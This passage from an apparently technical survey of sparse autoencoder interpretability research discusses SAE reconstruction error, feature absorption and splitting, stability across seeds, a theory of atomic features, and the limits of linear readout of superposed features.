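Gao and colleagues found that the error in their SAEs levelled off above zero as width increased. This gives reason to doubt that, when an SAE explains 85% of the variance, the other 15% consists of features that a wider dictionary would learn. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error directly in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

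They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error vector from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

A linear map from x predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The error's size was easier to predict, with 70–95% of its variance explained for most SAEs. Some predictability would be expected if features were missing, because the SAE would leave out the same directions every time and a linear map could pick them out of x. Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the linear map does not predict "nonlinear error".

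As the SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, the linear part shrank, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers where the most SAEs were available. It fell slightly at some other layers. The researchers infer that the nonlinear part contains few features that the SAEs have yet to learn. To check this, they trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are consistent with the inference but too small to confirm it.

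Using a better search to choose latents from the same dictionary reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. That part still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added. They conclude that making SAEs wider may not be the best way to explain more of a model's behaviour, and suggest trying penalties other than sparsity.

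Small and large SAEs also tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly, so a good average can hide contexts in which an SAE consistently fails. Such failures might explain why Smith and colleagues' probes for harmful intent did worse on the reconstructions than on the original activations when the data distribution shifted.

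## How stable the learned features are

Researchers have no list of a real model's features to check an SAE against, but they can compare two SAEs trained on the same activations. If the features an SAE finds belong to the model, the second SAE should find largely the same ones. Agreement would not prove that the features are right, since both SAEs can make the same mistake. But where they disagree, the features an SAE finds depend partly on how researchers chose to train it.

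### Splitting and absorption

Width is one such choice. When Bricken and colleagues widened an SAE, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in a Gemma Scope SAE, with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if a person can find and combine the parts, but it means that the chosen width helps determine how finely the SAE divides a concept.

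Absorption is more troublesome because it leaves a latent that seems to track a feature but fails to fire on some tokens that have it. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of various words and zeroed one latent at a time. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 hurt the model's performance far more than zeroing any other latent. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the activation. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction,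 zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the information that the word starts with S.

SAE training rewards this arrangement. Let f_S and f_short be perpendicular directions of length one, each with strength 1 when active. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| First latent fires on | All S words | All S words except "short" |
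| First latent's direction | f_S | f_S |
| Second latent fires on | "short" | "short" |
| Second latent's direction | f_short | f_short + f_S |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | f_S + f_short | f_S + f_short |

Both reconstruct every word perfectly, but absorption uses one latent fewer on "short". The change can also happen gradually. If a share δ of the S direction has moved into the second latent, the average sum of the two latents' values is

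p_short (2 − δ) + p_other

where p_short is the frequency of "short" and p_other that of all other S words. Each increase in δ lowers the penalty, so training pushes δ towards 1. With frequencies of 0.05 and 0.20, which Chanin and colleagues used in a toy experiment, the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

This proof allows the second decoder direction to have length √2, whereas researchers usually fix the length at one. With the length fixed, the second latent must fire at about 1.41 instead of 1, but this still incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents firing at 1 each. In the toy experiment, an SAE recovered four features perfectly when they fired independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and left the two unrelated features intact.

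Less regular data produces partial absorption. When the parent feature's strength varied a little, its latent fired at 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1. When the child sometimes appeared without its parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67. So even when a latent fires, its value can understate the feature's strength.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. This rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. It is probably an underestimate because the test counts only cases where the main latents are inactive and one other latent clearly replaces them. The test also works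 only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, after which the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

Spelling is a convenient test because the right answers are known, but the mechanism applies to any general concept with specific cases. Someone who monitors a latent to detect deception would find convincing examples among the texts that activate it most, but could not tell from those texts which kinds of deception fail to activate it.

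### What Matryoshka SAEs fix, and what they cost

A Matryoshka SAE removes much of the incentive for absorption by requiring small inner dictionaries to reconstruct the activation on their own. Suppose one inner dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. On "short", the activation f_S + f_short has a squared length of 2, so the inner dictionary's squared error is 2 if the S latent doesn't fire and 1 if it does. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly either way, but absorption now adds 1 to the loss every time "short" appears.

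Bussmann and colleagues tested this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with inner dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, nested in a full dictionary of 65,536. At an L0 of 40, they found:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Standard | About 50% longer |

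The loss in reconstruction is small, and at higher L0 it had little effect on how well the model predicted text from the reconstruction. A smaller model trained on children's stories gives a more natural example than spelling. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that still fired on "Lily".

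Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such defects come from short-sighted training objectives rather than fundamental limits of SAEs. Their results support this for absorption. The conclusion does not extend as easily to stability, because *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. The small inner dictionaries may also have a different defect that affects SAEs with too few latents.

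### Too few latents, or too few active ones

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that an SAE with fewer latents than the model has features merges features that tend to occur together, which they call hedging. Hedging comes from training the SAE to reconstruct its input and gets worse as SAEs get narrower, unlike absorption, which comes from training for sparsity and gets worse as they get wider.

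Hedging reduces reconstruction error in the "short" example. Suppose the SAE has only one latent for both features and no biases. If the latent points along f_S, it misses f_short on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it points along 0.97 f_S + 0.23 f_short instead, the error falls to about 0.038. But this latent represents f_S less accurately, because it adds a bit of "short" to every word that starts with S.

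Chanin and colleagues consider it almost certain that SAEs for language models have too few latents and that the features are correlated. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs perform worse than supervised methods. Widening the SAE should reduce hedging but encourages absorption. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE should be especially prone to hedging because they are narrow. The team proposes a modified version to address this.

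The features an SAE learns also depend on its L0, the number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on toy data in which an average of 11 features were active at once. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, especially those for the most frequent features.

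An L0 that is even slightly too low can distort the learned features. In a smaller toy model with a true L0 of 2, an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 mixed features that tended to occur together. When features tended not to occur together, its latents contained negative amounts of them. Setting L0 too high therefore seems safer than setting it too low, but researchers often treat a lower L0 as better in itself, and nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

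### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and the same sparsity, and both were trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

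Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

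Most latents had either a close counterpart or a poor one, so the result doesn't depend on many latents falling just below the 0.7 threshold. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another seed would produce.

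Wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents had less overlap between seeds, while longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity, which helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% of latents in common. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between seeds, because longer training and fewer active latents make absorption worse but increased the overlap. They attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local minima, and regard an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

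According to the DeepMind team, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Similarities between these SAEs may therefore exaggerate how stable SAE training is.

Disagreement between SAEs matters less if the unmatched latents have little effect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE, across several models, widths and designs. The stable latents accounted for most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Removing an unstable latent had little effect, and most unstable latents responded to rare surface patterns in the text. These results are reassuring for describing a model's typical behaviour, but less so for finding something rare.

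### Units that break down into other units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger dictionaries get closer to a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

Bussmann and colleagues tested completeness by comparing SAEs for GPT-2 Small with widths from 768 to 98,304. They used a method called stitching, in which they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents lowered the error, so they added information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others raised it because the combined SAE now represented the same thing twice. Using these latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE usually gave a sparser representation. When the width doubled,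 about a third of the larger SAE's latents were new. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, but the other two-thirds of the larger SAE's latents represented information the smaller SAE already captured in a different way.

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These directions often resembled latents from smaller SAEs. The team concludes that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce canonical units, and suggests trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task.

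The meta-SAE experiment shows that the "Einstein" latent is not atomic, but the model may still have atomic features, because absorption would produce the same result. If the model has separate features for Einstein, scientists and Germany that nearly always occur together, an SAE can use fewer active latents by combining their directions into one. A meta-SAE would then separate what the first SAE had combined. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

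### The atomic theory

The strongest reply to these results came in 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model can have one true set of features even though SAEs of different sizes and seeds disagree. All three had previously argued for SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, which they call a postulate:

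f(x) = A z(x) for every text x

Here f(x) is the model's vector for the text, the M columns of A are feature directions of length one, called atoms in this theory, and z(x) contains their strengths, at most K of which are above zero for any text. A must also satisfy a form of restricted isometry, which ensures that two different sets of K strengths cannot give the same vector.

The first theorem says that the atoms are the only efficient description. Suppose another dictionary, with m directions and at most k active at once, also represents every text exactly. Then it must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its directions, if any of these conditions holds:

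- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

A smaller dictionary can therefore describe everything only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many directions as the true one.

The theorem assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. This assumption rules out the "red triangle" shortcut, because one direction can replace "red" and "triangle" only if their strengths stay in a fixed ratio. But it also rules out ordinary hierarchies, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

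The second theorem, which the team calls the recovery principle, covers SAEs that have fewer latents than there are atoms and reconstruct activations only approximately. Let pᵢ be the share of training texts in which atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. The combined frequency of all atoms after the first m is

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

If an SAE has m latents, uses the correct K and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, it recovers every atom for which

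pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. Missing a common atom would cost more error than the SAE could save on all the rare ones. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. This also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of the number of latents. Ignoring the unknown constant, that is 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents and about 360 for one with 131,072. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guarantee covers, and they hope for a stronger theorem. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

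A third theorem extends recovery to hierarchies in which each parent has two children. Under its assumptions, a large enough SAE has latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child, although the latents' directions may still be mixed. This result is compatible with the proof that training rewards absorption because the two proofs rest on different assumptions. Chanin and colleagues assume a penalty on every active latent. In the atomic theory, the SAE can use K latents without penalty, so switching off the parent's latent has no benefit. The strengths of parent and child also vary separately, so one latent cannot represent both.

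If this explanation is right, absorption in a TopK SAE results from setting k too low. *A is for Absorption* reports an experiment that fits this explanation, in which a BatchTopK SAE trained with k = 2 on 12 toy features showed absorption. The stated feature frequencies imply that 2.14 features were active on average, so k was slightly too low.

### Testing the theory on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million vectors, raising k from 32 to 128 as the width increased.

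The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 between directions, 72.6% of latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE and 69.4% in the Nemotron SAE of the same width had matches at all five larger widths. Matching latents by when they fire instead of by direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%. At a width of 32,768, only 48.5% of latents for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron had matching directions in every larger SAE, even though there were only two larger SAEs.

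The second is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Across pairs of five training sets, 26–59% of latents matched. At most 15% of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which data varies most) matched, and usually almost none did. Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because many of them account for similar amounts of variation and a small change in the data can rotate them.

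The third is that large SAEs should recover both general concepts and their specific cases. The researchers looked for the best single latent for first letters and two-letter prefixes, for continents and countries, and for biological groups from kingdoms down to genera. Average F1 peaked at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level. For the letter "a" in the Gemini SAEs, they also found a parent that disappears and returns. The table shows the share of words with each prefix on which the "a" latent fired:

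| Width | k | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The team explains this with an example in which the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent for all three learns a mixture of them, which fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on both animals. With three, it can learn each atom separately. On this account, hedging and splitting are stages on the way to learning the atoms separately, and Anthropic's clusters of similar latents, such as those for San Francisco landmarks, would be mixtures that share an atom.

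However, the largest SAE in the table also has four times as many active latents, so width is not the only variable that changes. When the researchers used k = 128 at every width, the dip disappeared. They infer that too tight a sparsity constraint may be the main cause of splitting. This supports the theory's emphasis on choosing the right K, but it weakens the claim that increasing width alone recovers lost parent features.

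The evidence is also limited because an embedding model's single vector for a text may be structured differently from the activations a chat model computes at each token. The team suggests testing those activations next. The theory also requires a suitable K, which nobody can observe directly. Most importantly, the theorems assume linearity rather than prove it. Passing the tests makes the postulate more plausible, but stable latents could also come from the text itself. Heap and colleagues found easily described latents even in transformers with random weights, because text has sparse structure. That structure could persist across widths too, so a randomised embedding model would be a stricter baseline than principal components.

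### Contradiction or explanation?

The atomic theory does not dispute the seed results. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds and found the same decline in agreement:

| Width | Latents matched across seeds | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

At 32,768 latents, the share is a little above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found at the same width with a stricter test, which also compared encoders. They concluded that SAEs diverge as they get larger, and the falling share in the last column supports this. But the number of shared latents, in the middle column, also grows by a factor of 38, as the recovery principle would predict.

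The theory also predicts that common latents should be stable. In the wider SAEs, a latent's frequency predicted, with an AUC of 0.80–0.92, whether it persisted at larger widths. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequent latents appeared with every seed and the rarest with only one, although some unmatched latents fired often.

The theory explains less about the latents that don't match. One possibility is that each run picks up a different selection of rare atoms. If so, the share of latents unique to one run should keep falling towards zero as researchers train more SAEs. In the Pythia experiment, a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero. Nine seeds are too few to settle the question, since a very long list of rare atoms could produce a similar curve.

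Gerasimov and colleagues raise another possibility. They found that unstable latents lie in regions of activation space that recur from run to run, and different runs seem to divide the same region along different directions. A wide enough SAE with the right sparsity should eventually settle on one set of directions if the model has atoms there, but more width will not help if the region has no preferred directions. The seed comparison by Peng and colleagues cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it stopped at 32,768 latents, a quarter of their largest width.

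## Why linearly stored concepts may not be linearly readable

The atomic theory assumes that a model stores its features as a linear sum. Even if that is true, an SAE must still infer the individual features from that sum. Each latent does this with a linear function followed by a cut-off, which is the same form as a linear probe. Such a function can fail to recover a feature's strength when other features are also active. A model may therefore store a concept linearly in a way that neither a probe nor a single SAE latent can read.

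### Storage and readability

Researchers have often treated storage and readability as one claim. Elhage and colleagues, for example, wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can then select a feature in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two. Linear representation is the formula from the background section, x = a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a probe vector wᵢ with

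|wᵢ · x − aᵢ| < ε

for every input under consideration, where ε is the error that we are willing to accept. Substituting the sum for x gives

wᵢ · x = a₁(wᵢ · f₁) + … + aₘ(wᵢ · fₘ)

The product wᵢ · fᵢ should be close to 1. All the other products are interference and should be close to 0.

The probe vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, and it need not point along the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which it is almost perpendicular to its own feature as well. This helps explain why an SAE's encoder and decoder often have different directions for the same latent. The decoder direction describes how the model stores the feature and the encoder direction describes how to read it, so neither is the only correct direction.

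*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms. It calls superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the features and non-linear if only a more complicated decoder can.

### Three points that no line can separate

The three features in a plane are enough to prove that the two claims differ. Their directions are f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, 0.866) and f₃ = (−½, −0.866), and at most two of them are active at once. Suppose a probe has to detect whether f₁ is active with a strength above 0.5. Consider these activations:

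- 0.6f₁ + f₂ = (0.1, 0.866) is a positive example.
- 0.6f₁ + f₃ = (0.1, −0.866) is also a positive example.
- 0.1f₁ = (0.1, 0) is a negative example, and it lies exactly halfway between the other two.

If a negative example lies midway between two positive examples, no linear probe can separate the classes. The probe's score for the midpoint is the average of its scores for the two positive examples, so if both score above the threshold, the negative example does too.

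The activation still contains the answer. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and the point (0.1, 0.866) lies in the sector between f₁ and f₂, so those must be the active features. That leaves two equations with two unknowns:

a₁ − ½a₂ = 0.1 and 0.866a₂ = 0.866

The solution is a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 0.6. A decoder that works this way uses a different linear function in each sector. Its overall formula for the first feature is

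a₁ = max(0, x₁ + |x₂|/√3)

where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the activation. The absolute value is the part that a linear probe cannot reproduce.

### What a single latent can fire on

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it fails on these points for the same reason. More generally, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one ReLU latent can separate positive from negative examples only if the smallest convex regions around each class do not intersect.

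Requiring several latents to fire together doesn't help, because the region where they all fire is also convex and so includes the midpoint. But two latents could each detect one of our two positive examples. One would fire when x₁ + x₂/√3 is above 0.5, detecting f₁ with f₂, and the other when x₁ − x₂/√3 is above 0.5, detecting f₁ with f₃. This would look like feature splitting to a researcher, although f₁ is a single feature in the model.

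TopK latents are more flexible because they compete. Whether one fires depends on the scores of the others, and Zhang and colleagues note that its region can be non-convex and come in several pieces. The triangle shows how. Take a TopK SAE with k = 2 and give its three latents these scores:

- target latent: x₁ + 1.5
- first competitor: 2 − x₂/√3
- second competitor: 2 + x₂/√3

| Activation | Strength of f₁ | Target | First competitor | Second competitor | Target fires |
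|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6f₁ + f₂ | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.6f₁ + f₃ | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.1f₁ | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | No |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |

The target has the same score on the first three activations, so whether it fires on each of them depends only on the competition. With these scores, it fires exactly when f₁ is above 0.5. But we chose the scores by hand, and SAE training rewards good reconstruction rather than this kind of arrangement. Competition also has a drawback, since according to Hindupur and colleagues, TopK SAEs implicitly assume that an angle separates each concept from the rest and that every concept needs the same number of latents.

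### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a shorter list of measurements. Here the long list, a, holds the strengths of all m features, of which at most k are non-zero. The short list, x, is the activation, which has n numbers. If F is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, then x = Fa.

Recovery requires that two different sparse lists never produce the same activation. The usual condition that ensures this is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

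(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Fa‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for some δ below 1 and every list a with at most 2k non-zero entries. In words, F roughly preserves the length of sparse lists. The limit is 2k because the difference between two lists with k non-zero entries can have up to 2k of them. If two such lists gave the same activation, F would shrink their difference to zero, which the left-hand inequality forbids. (Peng and colleagues build this left-hand half into their atomic theory.) The triangle doesn't satisfy the condition, since f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, and recovery works there only because strengths cannot be negative.

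Random directions almost always have the property once n is a modest multiple of k log(m/k). A standard way to recover the strengths is then to choose, among all lists that reproduce x, the one with the smallest L1 norm. This is an optimisation problem that a computer solves separately for each activation. One family of algorithms starts with a = 0 and repeats the update

a ← ReLU(a + ηFᵀ(x − Fa) − ηλ)

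Each round computes the difference between the activation and the current reconstruction, adjusts each strength according to how well its direction matches that difference, subtracts a small amount from each strength to encourage sparsity, and sets any negative strengths to zero. FISTA, the version that appears repeatedly in this literature, adds momentum to converge faster.

In the first round, a is zero, so the update reduces to ReLU(ηFᵀx − ηλ), which is an SAE encoder with tied weights. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives each of the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders as a single step of such an algorithm, with freely learned weights to compensate for stopping early.

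In the triangle example, with η = 1 and a negligible λ, the estimate of f₁'s strength in 0.6f₁ + f₂ is 0.1 after the first round, then 0.45, 0.475 and 0.5625, and it converges to the true value of 0.6. For the negative example, 0.1f₁, the estimate is 0.1 from the first round onwards. Stopping after one round therefore gives both inputs the same estimate, although four rounds are enough to put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

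### How many dimensions each kind of reading needs

For non-linear recovery, compressed sensing has long had an answer, which is that n of order k log(m/k) is enough. Garg and colleagues worked out what happens if the decoder has to be linear and accurate for every combination of k features. They prove that n of order k² log m is enough and that n must be at least of order

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

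The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. With that many dimensions, any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, so k active features cannot produce an error above ε. The lower bound holds because, with fewer dimensions, some probe vector must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with exactly k of those features active pushes the reading off by more than ε. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help, because an increasing function keeps scores in the same order. If its output separates two classes, the linear score already did.

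*Stop Probing, Start Coding* puts numbers into the two formulas, with a million concepts of which 100 are active:

non-linear: 100 × ln(10,000) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920

linear: (10,000 / ln 100) × ln(10,000) = 2,171 × 9.21 ≈ 20,000

A typical language model has activations with 4,096 numbers, well above the first figure and far below the second.

This comparison is rough because both formulas leave out constant factors. The lower bound for linear decoders also applies only if the permitted error is above √5 · k^1.5 / √m, which is about 2.2 here. A decoder with that much error would be useless, since an absent feature and one at full strength differ by only 1. The figure of 20,000 therefore illustrates how the formula grows and is not a proven minimum. With 50 million concepts, the condition does hold for an error of one half, and the figures become about 1,300 and 28,500, so the gap between the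 two kinds of decoder is real.

### Typical inputs and worst cases

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a claim about recovery has to specify both the inputs and the method of reading. Garg and colleagues require a linear decoder to work for every possible combination of features, including the worst one. If the interference from k features with random directions all has the same sign, it adds up to about k/√n, so n must be of order k² to keep it small. If the signs are random, as in the earlier test with 3,200 features, the total is about √(k/n), so n of order k is enough, apart from the logarithm.

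Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound for this typical case. For any fixed set of k active features with random directions and no noise, a linear decoder reads all m strengths to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, if

n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions needed grows linearly in k, but the constants matter. For a million features with 100 active, an error of one half and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, more than three times 4,096. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder task with random inputs, in which the decoder must determine for every pair of features whether both are active. For the same million features, its large-k formulas give between 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions, depending on how strictly one counts errors and where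 the thresholds lie.

These figures are for reading all concepts at once. Reading one concept, as a probe does, is far easier. With 100 active features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference on one reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero, so an absent concept crosses it about 7 times in 10,000, which is excellent for a probe. But if a decoder applies the same threshold to a million concepts, about 700 absent ones cross it, compared with 100 that are present. The same activations can therefore work well for a linear probe but not for an encoder that has to read the whole dictionary.

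### The amortisation gap

Amortised inference is learning one fast function to replace a separate optimisation for every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the sparse code an encoder produces and the optimal one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to produce an optimal code for every activation.

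*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard SAE encoder isn't expressive enough to recover features exactly when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. In the triangle, exact recovery would require the first latent's score to equal x₁ + x₂/√3 in one sector and x₁ − x₂/√3 in another. No single linear function equals both, so more training cannot remove the error.

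The theorem does not give the size of the gap, so the researchers measured it on synthetic data with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They paired each feature with a latent and scored each method by the average correlation between true and estimated strengths. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and sparse coding, which optimises the strengths separately for each input, scored higher still. When every method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%.

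The results on GPT-2 Small were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 directions each, then had a language model describe 500 latents from each and predict where they fire. The median F1 was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and per-input sparse coding. They suspect that poor tuning lowered the score for sparse coding.

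O'Neill and colleagues think it is too restrictive to require a simple encoder, because a transformer's activations are the product of many rounds of computation. The requirement is meant to avoid finding features that the model cannot access. Vompa adds that transformers can do the kind of iterative decoding that FISTA performs. If so, a model could use features that no single linear step can read. However, the F1 scores measure only how easy the latents were to describe, not whether the model uses them.

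### New combinations of concepts

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, so it is most likely to fail on combinations it has not seen. The triangle example shows how this can happen to a probe. Suppose the training data contains only the pairs f₁ with f₂ and f₂ with f₃. The rule "x₁ + x₂/√3 is above 0.5" then detects strong f₁ perfectly. On the new pair a₁f₁ + a₃f₃, the same expression equals a₁ − a₃, so activity in f₃ can hide a strong f₁. If both strengths are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the rule misses three-quarters of the cases where f₁ is strong, and testing it on the training data would not reveal the problem.

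*Stop Probing, Start Coding* analyses a similar triangle and also tests a more powerful encoder on it, with an extra layer of 256 units. This encoder recovered the strengths almost perfectly on pairs seen in training, but it was completely wrong on the new pair because it assigned every point to a training pair. Fitting the training distribution better is therefore not enough to recover the strengths on new pairs.

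The main experiments use the same design with 50 to 10,000 concepts. The label is whether the first concept's strength is above 0.5. The first concept appears only with concepts from one half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the other half at test time. The key control is an oracle that runs FISTA with the true dictionary. Its accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97 for every number of concepts tested, so the activations contained enough information to predict the label. With up to 500 concepts, FISTA with a dictionary learned from the data (DL-FISTA) also did well, with an accuracy of 0.92 compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

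To find out which part of the SAE was at fault, the team kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Replacing a faulty encoder should have greatly improved the estimated strengths, but for most SAEs they hardly changed, because the decoder directions were wrong. The correlation with the true strengths stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either the original encoder or FISTA, while DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 with its own dictionary.

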